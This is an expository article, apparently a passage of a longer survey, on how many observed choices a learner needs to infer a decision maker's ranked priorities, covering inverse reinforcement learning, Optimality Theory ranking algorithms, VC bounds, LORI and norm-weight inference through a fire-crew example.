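*Reviving The Classics* (2025), on choosing comparisons for training language models, likewise recommends avoiding both problems by using comparisons in which the options differ a lot in their features and the outcome is uncertain.

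Villin and colleagues extend the idea from single choices to whole environments. They measure how much an environment reveals about a change in the reward by how sensitive the best policy is to that change. The learner needs fewer demonstrations when the best policy is more sensitive. If it isn't sensitive at all, more demonstrations from that environment don't help.

Fisher information also gives a rough margin of error, since the standard error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. The five conflicts between lives and property supply 1.8, so the standard error of t is about 0.75, even if the learner knows everything else about the weights. Lives and property swap places in the ranking if t falls by 1.1, only one and a half standard errors. For a margin of two standard errors, the learner would need about nine conflicts, or 1,840 call-outs.

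This looks worse than the earlier odds of 729 to 1 because the learner is considering more possibilities. The two-ranking calculation excluded in advance any crew that cares almost equally about lives and property, and such crews are the easiest to confuse with the real one. The approximation is crude with only five conflicts, but the direction of the difference is right.

Which crews are most informative depends on the measure. A 99% reliable crew reveals its ranking in one conflict, but each of its choices provides about a ninth as much Fisher information about the size of its preference as a choice by a 90% crew. The learner can hardly tell whether the 99% crew's preference is strong or overwhelming. To measure an exchange rate, the learner needs choices that the crew finds difficult.

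Difficulty alone doesn't make a choice informative. Xing distinguishes choices that are hard because the options are close in value from choices that are hard because the important difference is hidden. A crew that can't tell whether anyone is inside a warehouse may search it half the time, even if it would always put a life before the stock. In Xing's model, limited attention reduces α for that choice, and the information falls with the square of α. If α is zero, each option is equally likely and the choice carries no information about what the crew values.

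A perceptual experiment shows how large these effects can be. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true difference. Xing found that the participants' sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six. Near an even split, Fisher information therefore varied by a factor of 36. On average, one answer carried 0.33 bits about the signed difference between the bars but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This suggests that a fire log would be more useful if it recorded times as well as actions, since a crew's long pause before entering a building may show that the decision was close. However, judging angles is not the same as choosing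 between values.

### Rare situations set the sample size

The calculation that gave 598 call-outs is a special case of a published result. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) studied how many demonstrations a learner needs to see every state that an expert visits. Their simplest theorem assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, so one visit shows what the expert does there.

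Let p now be the chance that a single demonstration includes the rarest of these states. One demonstration misses that state with probability 1 − p, and N independent demonstrations all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. If the expert visits S different states, the chance of missing at least one is no more than S times this. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(S/δ) / p

For one state that appears in 0.5% of call-outs, and a 5% chance of missing it, the formula gives 600 call-outs, two more than the exact answer. For 100 states, each that rare, it gives 1,521, only about two and a half times as many, because S is inside the logarithm. Halving p, however, doubles the number of call-outs required.

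The theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and no learner can avoid the growth with 1/p. When a ranking depends on one kind of conflict, a learner can't infer the ranking from a log without that conflict, and the probability that a log of N demonstrations lacks it is exactly (1 − p)^N.

Lazzati and Metelli also covered experts who choose with some randomness. The learner must then see each state often enough to estimate how frequently the expert takes each action. The number of demonstrations still grows as 1/p, but also as 1/ε², where ε is the largest acceptable error in the reward. The fire crew's 750 call-outs have the same structure, since that figure is 3.74 conflicts multiplied by the 200 call-outs each one takes to appear.

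Longer recordings raise p. A fire service that records only the first ten minutes of each call-out will miss conflicts that develop later, when the fire spreads or a second alarm comes in. The learner needs fewer long recordings than short ones, but each long recording contains more steps. Lazzati and Metelli note that the best length depends on the problem.

The theorem requires more observations than are needed for a ranking alone, because it counts every state the expert visits, including those that have nothing to do with the ranking. If the crew rescues a horse from a canal once in 10,000 call-outs, the bound requires at least 30,000 call-outs, even if the rescue involves no conflict between values. To rank lives and property, the learner can ignore the horse rescue and use the rate of conflicts between those two values.

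## How many choices fix a strict ranking

A fire crew that weighs its values could have any exchange rate between lives and property, so the learner needs to see many conflicts to narrow it down. But a crew that strictly ranks lives, property and time has only six possible rankings. If it never goes against its ranking, its choice in one well-chosen conflict can rule out half of them or more.

Much of the theory comes from linguistics. Optimality Theory, which Prince and Smolensky introduced in 1993, holds that all languages have the same constraints on pronunciation and differ only in how they rank them. One constraint is against syllables that end in a consonant, and another is against dropping sounds. In English, the constraint against dropping sounds ranks higher, so speakers pronounce the "t" in "cat". Speakers of a language with the opposite ranking might say "ca". A child hears only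 the pronunciations and has to work out the ranking, much as the learner has to work out the crew's priorities from its call-outs.

### What one choice rules out

Under a strict ordering, the highest-ranked value on which two options differ decides between them. When the crew picks one option over another, the learner can therefore conclude that some value favouring the chosen option outranks every value favouring the rejected one. Riggle (2009), in *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory*, uses the linguist Alan Prince's notation for this. A value gets a W if it favours the chosen option (the winner), an L if it favours the rejected option (the loser), and an e if the two options are equal on it.

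| What the crew does | Lives | Property | Time | Conclusion | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a fire at once instead of waiting | W | W | e | None | 6 |
| Stays an extra hour to put out embers that threaten the building and the people next door | W | W | L | Lives or property outranks time | 4 |
| Searches a warehouse while the stock burns | W | L | e | Lives outrank property | 3 |
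| Makes a longer search that costs stock and an extra hour | W | L | L | Lives outrank property and time | 2 |

Attacking at once is an empty observation. It has no L, so every ranking predicts it, and all 970 routine call-outs are like this.

Staying for the embers is partly informative. It rules out the two rankings that put time first, but the crew may have stayed for the people or for the building. Any observation with an L and more than one W is partly informative.

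The warehouse search establishes that lives rank above property, because lives are the only value marked W. The longer search establishes that lives rank above both of the other values.

No ranking can explain an observation with an L and no W, such as the crew waiting in a routine call-out. Either the crew has lapsed or the learner is missing something.

What the learner records depends heavily on what counts as equal. Suppose the crew stays an extra hour to save a building, and the learner records e, W, L. If staying also exposes the firefighters to a one-in-a-million risk of death, the correct record is L, W, L, and the learner must conclude that property outranks lives. A crew with a strict ordering that put lives first would have left. Almost any two ways of fighting a fire differ slightly in risk, so such a crew would hardly ever choose based on property or time, and its log would contain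 very little about how it ranks them. The thresholds of Hüyük and colleagues avoid this by treating small differences as ties, but then someone has to choose the thresholds or infer them along with the ranking.

### Combining observations

Two observations can together settle a question that neither settles alone. Suppose the crew stays for the embers (W, W, L), and on another day breaks down an expensive door instead of waiting for the key, and so reaches the people inside sooner (W, L, W). The first choice shows that time does not come first and the second shows that property doesn't, so lives must.

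Prince's rule for combining observations, called fusion, gives the same answer mechanically. A value gets an L if it has an L in any observation, an e if it has an e in all of them, and a W otherwise. Here the result is W, L, L.

Fusion can also fill in comparisons the learner has never seen. The fire log has no conflicts between lives and time, but it has conflicts in which lives beat property (W, L, e) and others in which property beats time (e, W, L). These also fuse to (W, L, L).

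If a combination has an L but no W, the observations contradict each other. Suppose the crew later calls off a search to save both stock and time (L, W, W). This choice is compatible with the embers observation alone and with the door observation alone, but all three together give L, L, L, which means no value can come first.

A choice among several options gives one record for each rejected option, so a single call-out can sometimes reveal the whole ranking. Suppose the crew searches a warehouse and then stays to save what is left of the stock. It could instead have fought the fire first, saving more stock at greater risk to the watchman, or left straight after the search. The comparison with fighting first gives W, L, e, which ranks lives above property, and the comparison with leaving gives e, W, L, which ranks property above time. Riggle describes the same effect in a small model of syllables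 with five constraints, where some words are enough to identify the language and others give no information about it. But the learner has to know which options the crew turned down, and logs usually record only what people did.

### Conflicts, questions and mistakes

For k values, k − 1 well-placed conflicts fix the ranking, one between each value and the next one down. The fire crew's ranking takes two conflicts, one between lives and property and one between property and time.

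Fixing a strict ranking of k values takes at least k − 1 choices between two options. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the crew's choice only if those two values favour different options and all the higher values are tied. Each choice can therefore rule out at most one of the k − 1 rankings that differ from the true one by such a swap.

A learner that doesn't know the ranking can't tell in advance which conflicts are well placed. Suppose it can ask the fire chief yes-or-no questions. There are k! possible rankings of k priorities, and in the worst case each answer leaves at least half of the remaining rankings possible, so the learner needs at least log₂(k!) answers. Three priorities have six possible rankings, and two answers can distinguish only four, so the learner may need a third.

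To find a ranking from data it already has, the learner can use Recursive Constraint Demotion, which Tesar and Smolensky published in 1993. As Eisner (2000), in *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory*, explains, it builds the ranking from the top down:

1. Find a value that has no L in any of the remaining observations, and give it the next place in the ranking.
2. Delete every observation in which that value has a W, because the ranking now explains it.
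3. Repeat with the remaining values. If each of them has an L somewhere, no ranking fits the data.

In the fire log, assuming no lapses, lives never have an L, so they rank first. Ranking lives first deletes the five conflicts between lives and property, which contained property's only L's, so property ranks second and time last. Eisner showed that careful bookkeeping keeps the procedure's running time proportional to the size of the table of W's, L's and e's.

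Without those five conflicts, neither lives nor property would have an L at the start. The algorithm would pick one arbitrarily and still return a complete ranking. The ranking is certain only if there was just one candidate at every step.

Other versions keep a provisional ranking, use it to predict each choice, and revise it after a mistake. Riggle gives k(k − 1)/2 as the most mistakes that Recursive Constraint Demotion can make for k values, and *Convergence of error-driven ranking algorithms* proves the same limit for learners that start with all values level and only move them down. The limit comes from counting downward moves. The value that comes first in the true ranking never moves, the next one falls by at most one level, the one after that by at most two, and so on. Each mistake uses at least one of these moves.

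Suppose the learner first sees the crew stay late to save property, and moves time below property. Then it sees the crew search for people while the stock burns, and moves property below lives, which leaves property level with time again. It needs another conflict between property and time to put time last. If a tie counts as a mistake, the learner has made three, the maximum for three values. If the conflict between lives and property had come first, it could have learned the ranking with two mistakes.

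*Sampling Rankings* (Riggle, 2010) describes a strategy with a tighter limit. The learner keeps every ranking that fits the observations so far and predicts the option that most of them favour. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining rankings, so the learner makes at most log₂(k!) mistakes for k values. In Riggle's example with four constraints, three wrong predictions in a row cut the rankings from 24 to 8, then to 3, then to 1. However, counting the remaining rankings exactly can be intractable when there are many values, so Riggle suggests sampling them instead.

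| Values | Possible rankings | Well-placed conflicts needed | Yes-or-no answers needed in the worst case, at least | Most mistakes, demotion | Most mistakes, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 9 | 22 | 45 | 21 |
| 20 | 2.4 quintillion | 19 | 62 | 190 | 61 |

These numbers are small compared with the number of possible rankings, but they are counts of conflicts, answers and mistakes, not call-outs. A learner could watch thousands of routine call-outs between mistakes.

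### A guarantee that reversed priorities can meet

The standard way to estimate how many observations a learner needs is to use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of its set of hypotheses. This is the size of the largest set of yes-or-no questions for which every pattern of answers fits at least one hypothesis. Seeing some of those answers doesn't help predict the rest, so a learner with a higher VC dimension needs more data.

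With three values, the questions "do lives outrank property?" and "does property outrank time?" have four patterns of answers, and at least one ranking fits each. Adding "does time outrank lives?" makes eight patterns, but two are circular, so no ranking fits them. Any three questions have eight patterns of answers, and there are only six rankings, so no set of three has a ranking for every pattern. The VC dimension is therefore two.

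Riggle proved that the VC dimension is k − 1 for any k above one. It is at least this large because each pattern of outcomes for the conflicts between neighbouring values has a ranking that produces it. To show that it is no larger, Riggle takes any set of conflicts for which every pattern is possible and removes one conflict. Some value can then also be removed while every pattern remains possible for the conflicts that are left. Otherwise, each value would be the only remaining W under some pattern, and an L in the removed conflict would cancel one of those W's and leave a contradiction. Each additional value therefore allows at most one additional conflict. Two values allow only one conflict, so k values allow at most k − 1.

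Riggle then quotes a result of Blumer and colleagues from 1989. If the VC dimension is d, and the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all its observations, then it needs no more than

m = (4/ε) × (d ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ))

observations to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of ending up with an error rate below ε. The error rate is the share of new cases, drawn from the same source, that the learner gets wrong.

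For three values, d is 2, and for 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. An error rate of 10% then requires 40 × (2 ln 120 + ln 40), or 531 observations. The fire log has nearly twice as many, but that is less reassuring once we calculate how often each ranking would be wrong about this crew.

| Ranking the learner settles on | Wrong predictions per 1,000 call-outs |
|---|---|
| Lives, property, time (the true ranking) | 0 |
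| Property, lives, time | 5 |
| Property, time, lives | 5 |
| Lives, time, property | 25 |
| Time, lives, property | 25 |
| Time, property, lives | 30 |

A learner that ranks lives and property in the wrong order easily meets the 10% guarantee. Every ranking meets it, including the exact reverse of the true one, so the learner could have met it without looking at the log.

The permitted error rate has to be below 0.5% to exclude the reversed ranking. At 0.4%, the formula gives 1,000 × (2 ln 3,000 + ln 40), or 19,702 call-outs.

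This is far more than the learner needs. If the crew never lapses, 598 call-outs would be enough, because they have a 95% chance of including a conflict between lives and property and will almost certainly include one between property and time. The formula gives a much larger number because it has to hold for any mixture of call-outs and for the worst ranking that fits the data.

Even without knowing the conflict rates, the learner can do better by counting rankings. A ranking that is wrong more than 0.4% of the time has less than a 0.996^N chance of fitting N call-outs. There are five wrong rankings, so after 1,149 call-outs the chance that at least one ranking this inaccurate fits them all is below 5%. Riggle's bound grows more slowly with the number of values, but its constants are so large that, at this error rate, it is smaller only when there are more than a hundred trillion values.

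The permitted error rate matters much more than the choice of formula. A learner can meet a guarantee about average accuracy and still miss a priority entirely, unless the error rate is below the share of cases in which that priority matters. Whoever sets the error rate therefore has to know that share.

### When the data show only what people chose

The W's and L's require knowing what the crew rejected. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) studies what a learner can do without this information. Its example is an online shop that has a list of past sales but no record of what else the customers considered. The paper assumes that customers share a strict ordering of attributes, such as colour and engine type, and buy higher-ranked items more often.

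If every attribute has two options, the best-fitting ranking puts the attribute with the most one-sided choices first. For example, if 95% of buyers choose red over yellow and 60% choose diesel over petrol, colour ranks above engine type. This ranking is fast to compute even for long lists of attributes.

The sufficient number of sales grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. Going from 3 attributes to 30 raises this bound by less than half at 95% confidence. The other factors have larger effects. Halving the permitted error quadruples the bound, and doubling the number of options per attribute can multiply it by as much as 16.

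Fargier and colleagues measure this error by how far the learned ranking moves each item from its true place, not by the share of wrong predictions. They weight each item by how often people choose it, reasoning that mistakes about unpopular items matter less, a sensible assumption for selling cars.

An error measure that discounts rare outcomes is less sensible for a fire crew. Suppose the log records only whether the people and the property were safe at the end. Both were safe in 99.5% of call-outs, only the people in 0.45% and only the property in 0.05%. A learner that ranks property above lives swaps the two rare outcomes, which produces an error of only 0.001 on a scale from zero to one. The bound requires more than 80 million call-outs to guarantee an error small enough to rule out this reversal. A learner could need far fewer, but under this measure the reversal will always be a negligible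 error.

Outcomes also depend on what was possible. If people rarely die in fires but barns often burn down, lives will be saved more consistently than barns, whatever the crew's priorities. The learner would then rank lives first even for a crew that cared only about barns.

### When no ranking fits

Real crews sometimes lapse, and even one lapse can leave the learner with no ranking that fits. At a rate of one lapse in ten conflicts, the fire crew has about a 4% chance of deciding all 25 conflicts between property and time the same way and all five between lives and property the same way. Recursive Constraint Demotion would therefore report failure about 96% of the time.

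The learner could instead look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest observations. Schmitt and Martignon (2006) showed in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* that this is much harder. They studied take-the-best, a rule of thumb from psychology. Someone using it to guess which of two German cities is larger might ask whether only one is a state capital, then whether only one has a team in the national football league, and stop at the first difference. The rule's accuracy depends on the order of the questions.

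Schmitt and Martignon proved that finding the order with the fewest errors is NP-complete. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For the proof, they took a known hard problem, finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, and turned it into a ranking problem. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an order whose number of errors is within a fixed multiple of the minimum, however large that multiple is.

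The difficulty disappears if some order fits all the data. The learner can choose the question that makes the fewest errors, set aside the comparisons it decides, and repeat. Schmitt and Martignon proved that this method always finds an order with no errors if one exists. Take-the-best, which ranks questions by how often each is right when it distinguishes the cities, can miss such an order. When no order fits all the data and there are k questions, the method makes at most k times the minimum number of errors, and in some cases at least k/2 times the minimum.

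This hardness is mostly irrelevant for a short list of values. With three values, the learner can try all six rankings. Even 20 values are manageable, because the number of errors a value adds depends only on which values rank above it, not on their order. A program can therefore work through about a million sets of higher-ranked values instead of 2.4 quintillion rankings. The hardness matters more for learners that have to rank hundreds of features.

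This limit is also on computation rather than data, since the VC dimension is still at most k and the number of observations needed grows only in proportion to the number of values. Finding the ranking with the fewest errors also treats all lapses alike, whereas methods built for noisy choices model how likely each lapse is.

### Why one reward function cannot express a strict ordering

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a single reward function. If the values are continuous quantities, such as risk and dollars, no single reward function can represent a strict ranking of them.

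Suppose a single reward function could represent a strict ordering of risk above property. For each level of risk, take the interval between the reward for saving no property and the reward for saving $1 million. Under a strict ordering, the whole interval for a lower risk must lie above the whole interval for a higher one. Each interval contains a fraction, and because the intervals don't overlap, each needs a different one. However, a numbered list can include every fraction but not every level of risk between 0 and 1, so there are too few fractions for each level to have its own. Hüyük and colleagues note more generally that k reward functions in strict order can't represent a strict ordering of k + 1 continuous quantities.

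Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain the problem using expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Its continuity axiom requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. For a crew, A might be saving the stock with nobody hurt, B losing the stock with nobody hurt, and C a death. A crew that strictly ranks lives above stock prefers A to B, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of death, so no gamble is exactly as good as B.

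Hausner proved in 1954 that someone who satisfies every axiom except continuity still acts as if maximising expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in order. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when a single outcome is infinitely worse than the rest: the probability of avoiding it, and the expected utility if it doesn't happen.

Steeply decreasing weights can reproduce a strict ranking if each value has a limited number of levels. If lives, property and time are each either saved or lost, weights of 4, 2 and 1 work, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. Schmitt and Martignon use powers of two this way for any number of yes-or-no questions. If each value has ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 work, because one level of the first value adds 100 and the other two values together add at most 99.

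For quantities such as dollars, the weight on the higher value must exceed the largest possible gain on the lower values divided by the smallest possible difference on the higher one. In the earlier example, with up to $50 million of property at stake and risk differences of at least a tenth of a percentage point, this threshold was $50 billion per life. If time ranks below property, and call-outs last up to ten hours while property losses differ by at least $1,000, an hour must be worth less than $100. These weights no longer guarantee the ranking if a $60 million warehouse catches fire. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly note that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

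They also caution that strict orderings suit only objectives that people can't trade off, which may be less common in practice. This matters because so few conflicts are enough only when the learner assumes a strict ordering. If a crew gives up $100,000 of stock to lower a watchman's risk of death by one percentage point, such a learner will conclude that the crew would give up $100 million to lower the risk by a thousandth of a point. But a crew that values a life at $15 million would make the same choice about the watchman, and would refuse to give up even $200,000 for the same one-point reduction.

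## Methods that recover priorities from noisy choices

A fire crew that sometimes acts against its own priorities can produce a log of choices that no strict ranking fits, so a learner working with real data needs to assign a probability to every choice. It can then look for the priorities that make the whole log most probable. Four methods of this kind differ mainly in what information the learner needs beforehand.

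### Ordered rewards with thresholds

Hüyük and colleagues developed a method called lexicographically-ordered reward inference, or LORI. It uses a set of comparisons, each recording which of two options someone preferred, to infer a few reward functions in order of priority, with a threshold for each.

Each reward function r has its own consistency α and threshold ε. The probability that option A wins on that value is

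P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(A) − r(B) − ε)))

Swapping A and B gives the probability that B wins, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. With two values,

P(A over B) = P(A wins on value 1) + P(tie on value 1) × P(A wins on value 2)

Each further value adds a term in which all the higher values tie.

Suppose the crew in the warehouse fire has a threshold for lives of one percentage point of risk, with a consistency of 4 per point, and a threshold for property of $50,000, with a consistency of 2 per $100,000. The ground-floor search is half a point riskier than the full search but saves $200,000 more. The two searches tie on lives 88% of the time. Overall, the crew picks the ground-floor search 83.9% of the time and the full search 12.5%, and the searches tie on both values in the other 3.6% of cases.

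Fighting the fire at once is 2.5 points riskier than the ground-floor search. The crew would choose it over that search at most once in 400 times, however much property it saved. Under a weighted sum, saving enough property could raise the rate above that limit.

LORI adjusts the reward functions and thresholds together until the observed comparisons are as probable as possible. It uses measured features to infer both what each priority consists of and how the priorities are ordered, so unlike the methods for strict rankings, it doesn't need a ready-made list of values to sort.

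Hüyük and colleagues tested this on simulated chemotherapy, where each dose shrank the tumour but also lowered the patient's white blood cell count. The top priority was to keep the average count above five, and the second was to keep the tumour small. The learner was trained on 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment and then predicted 1,000 new ones.

| Method | Learned from | Correct predictions |
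|---|---|---|
| LORI, two ordered rewards | Comparisons | 92.4% (± 2.7) |
| T-REX, one reward | Comparisons | 89.1% (± 0.6) |
| Bayesian IRL, one reward | Demonstrations by clinicians who acted at random half the time | 88.1% (± 1.0) |

LORI's lead is modest, and its results varied much more across the five runs. Its advantage was larger in treatment. When compared with the clinicians' own policy, a policy trained on LORI's rewards produced the preferred outcome 71.5% of the time, against 65.7% for T-REX and 75.1% for the best possible policy. When Hüyük and colleagues replaced the ordered priorities with a weighted sum, LORI predicted 96.9% of comparisons correctly and T-REX 97.0%, so allowing for an ordering barely reduced accuracy.

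This test was favourable because every dose helped one value and hurt the other, whereas lives and property rarely conflict in the fire log.

### What 2.4 million comparisons buy

Hüyük and colleagues also applied LORI to real decisions about donated livers in the United States. Their data covered 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019 and 3,942 organs. They counted each allocation as a preference for the recipient over everyone else who was waiting, which produced 2,450,718 comparisons. They defined need as greater when a patient would survive fewer days without a transplant, and benefit as the number of extra days a transplant would give. They used statistical models to estimate both.

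In T-REX's single reward, one day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, whatever the size of the difference. LORI put need first. Hüyük and colleagues concluded that no difference in benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. This fits American practice, in which the sickest patients receive the first offers and clinicians then accept or decline them.

Here, one factor "outweighs" another if the patient it favors is more likely to get the organ. With the published weights, a patient whose need is 65 days greater has only about an even chance of getting the organ over someone who would benefit far more. The chance rises to 71% at 130 days and 98% at a year. These figures ignore the first reward's tiny weight on benefit, which would let a large enough benefit outweigh somewhat more than 65 days of need.

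The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the comparisons came from only 3,942 allocations, with about 622 from each. One choice among 623 patients can carry at most 9.3 bits of information, while 622 independent yes-or-no answers could carry 622 bits. If a patient received a liver for a reason missing from the data, such as living near the donor's hospital, that reason would affect all 622 comparisons from that allocation. In the worst case, treating the comparisons as independent would make the calculated margin of error 25 times too small.

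What the sample does provide is variety. To locate a threshold, the learner needs conflicts of many sizes, and the fire log may not contain them. Suppose every conflict between lives and property involves one percentage point of risk, and the crew protects the person 90% of the time. Several thresholds fit this equally well:

| Threshold for lives | Consistency per point | Crew protects the person at one point of risk | At half a point |
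|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.5 points | 4.4 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.9 points | 22 | 90% | Almost never |

More conflicts at one point of risk would never separate these crews, but a few dozen at half a point probably would.

Even with a large and varied sample, the liver data can't show whether clinicians put need first by their own judgment or because of the allocation rules. Need and benefit also overlap by construction. Both depend on the estimate of how long the patient would survive without a transplant, so an error in that estimate shifts both.

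Low priorities can be hard to recover too. In another simulation, Hüyük and colleagues gave a decision maker ten ordered rewards and gave the learner 10,000 comparisons. Predictions stopped improving once the learner used seven rewards. The last three mattered only when all the rewards above them tied, and their effect was smaller than the noise.

### Norms with weights

Some priorities are rules about the order of events, such as "nobody leaves until the crew has searched every floor". Linear temporal logic can express these rules precisely, with operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, represented each norm as a formula in this logic plus a weight. They tried it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

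| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

The robot may suspend a norm for one step, but this incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Penalties count 1% less for each step they lie in the future. The robot picks the plan with the lowest expected penalty.

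Suppose there is broken glass on the floor. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. Leaving it for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 5,001, because there is a one-in-eight chance that a person walks in and gets hurt. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass. If it can warn the person, though, it does that instead and leaves the glass. The penalty is then 103.96, of which 3.96 is for probably interrupting a phone call and 100 is for a room that stays dirty forever.

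Violating a norm of weight 1 for long enough can therefore carry half the penalty of violating one of weight 200. If future penalties shrank by 0.4% per step instead of 1%, the penalty for the permanently dirty room would be 250, and the robot would vacuum up the glass even though it could warn the person. A learner that recovers the weights still needs the discount factor to determine which norm takes priority. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting future wrongs debatable.

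They set these weights by hand. Their 2018 follow-up, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, works backwards from behaviour. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as finding the weights for a given set of norms that best fit a finite set of trajectories from a teacher who follows them. The 2018 method measures the fit by relative entropy, which says how far one probability distribution is from another:

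relative entropy = Σ p × ln(p / q)

If p is the observed frequency of each kind of behaviour and q is the model's prediction, minimising this sum gives the same weights as maximising the probability of the log.

Rare conflicts hardly affect such an average. Suppose an otherwise accurate model of the fire crew ranks property above lives, so it predicts that the crew will protect the person 10% of the time instead of 90%. This error adds 1.76 to the sum for each conflict between the two, but less than 0.009 to the average over all call-outs. If the crew lapsed in 2% of routine call-outs and the model predicted 0.5%, that error would add about 0.013 per routine call-out, or 0.012 to the average over all 1,000 call-outs. If only one of the two errors could be corrected, the model would fit better with the right lapse rate and the wrong ranking.

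One argument for this approach over ordinary IRL is that it makes an agent's behavior easier to explain. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) cites two criticisms of IRL: people may find reward functions hard to understand and correct, and some moral and social goals may depend on time in ways too complex for a reward function to represent. Scheutz and Little add that an agent with explicit norms can point to them when it justifies an action, whereas it can use a learned reward only to choose one.

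The point about time is weaker than it sounds, because a reward function can penalise leaving before the search is complete if the state records which floors the crew has searched, not only where the crew is now. Kasenberg and Scheutz do much the same by adding a small memory to the state for each norm. This takes a lot of computation, since the number of states and actions grows exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms and two memory states for each, the model has 1,024 times as many of both. Scheutz and Little say that the weight-fitting methods were feasible only in small domains.

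Priorities that vary with circumstances increase the number of states further. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020) reduce the computation by separating the context from the state. In their example, a robot waiter crosses a 15-by-15 room while guests ask for drinks or snacks. If each of ten guests wants a drink, a snack or nothing, there are 59,049 combinations of requests, and including them in the state would give more than 13 million states. Guo and colleagues instead give each norm its own reward function over the robot's 225 positions, and learn a second function that sets how much each norm counts in the current context. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of norms.

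This saves computing time, but it doesn't supply missing observations. To learn that a fire crew puts lives first in hospitals, the learner needs observations of conflicts in hospitals or an assumption that the priority carries over from other buildings. Hüyük and colleagues made a similar assumption when they used LORI to find the age at which simulated clinicians switched priorities. The learner had 1,000 comparisons, but its model already included age and the shape of its effect on priorities.

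### First what a value means, then how much it counts

A norm against letting people come to harm is only as good as the formula that defines harm. The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learns the definitions from experts before it learns anyone's priorities:

1. For each value, experts compare pairs of trajectories and state how much better one is than the other on that value. The learner fits a function that scores each action.
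2. The learner keeps these scores fixed and observes someone's behaviour. It looks for the weights under which a simulated agent would take each action in each state as often as that person does.

Separating the steps helps when conflicts are scarce, because only the second step depends on them. Experts can judge how well a call-out protected property whether or not lives were at stake, so even routine call-outs are useful in the first step.

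Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for the simulated high-rise fire, which had 1,200 states and seven actions, and 7,000 for the road network. The trajectories were up to 50 actions long. They came from simulated agents that took a random action 80% of the time, so the comparisons probably covered many situations that competent people would avoid.

The researchers checked the learned scores on 1,000 new pairs of trajectories and combined the values with a range of weights. The scores gave the right preference for every pair on the roads and for about 99% of pairs in the fire. The roads were easier because each value was a simple function of fuel use, travel time or a comfort cost. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proved that if a value is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough. That would be four trajectories for the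 roads, but someone choosing them would have to know beforehand that the value had this form.

Each of these comparisons also gave the learner far more information than a yes-or-no answer would, because it included the exact strength of the preference, such as 0.9 for a difference in score of 2.2. The learner would need about 900 noisy yes-or-no answers to estimate that 0.9 to within 0.02. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate trajectories on a scale instead, which is more practical but less exact.

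The second step recovered the simulated firefighters' weights almost perfectly. Using the learned scores and weights, the learner predicted more than 99% of their preferences between random pairs of trajectories. For the drivers, accuracy ranged from 95% to 99.8%. The lowest figure was for the driver described in the first section. The learner had copied that driver's routes exactly with the wrong weights, so the error showed up in the comparisons of random trips but not in the routes.

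But in both cases the learner had the agents' complete policies, which is equivalent to an unlimited log. The accurate weights therefore show that the method can work in principle, but not how many call-outs it needs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that they have not yet tested it on real data from step-by-step decisions.

### Constraints as top priorities

Constraint inference assumes that the learner already knows the reward and only has to learn what the person refuses to do in pursuit of it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a simple reward plus a few hard constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly than a complicated reward. Hüyük and colleagues point out that combining a reward with hard constraints is a special case of a strict ordering, in which the reward matters only if every constraint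 holds.

The algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. If a constraint forbids trajectories that would otherwise have had a combined probability of m, each remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − m) times as probable. The best constraint is therefore the one with the largest m that still allows everything the person did.

Suppose the learner knows that the fire crew cares about property and time, and its model predicts that a crew with no rule against sacrificing people would save the property in 90% of conflicts between property and lives. If the crew protects the person every time, each choice is ten times as probable with the rule as without it. After five such choices, the likelihood ratio is 100,000 to 1 in favour of the rule.

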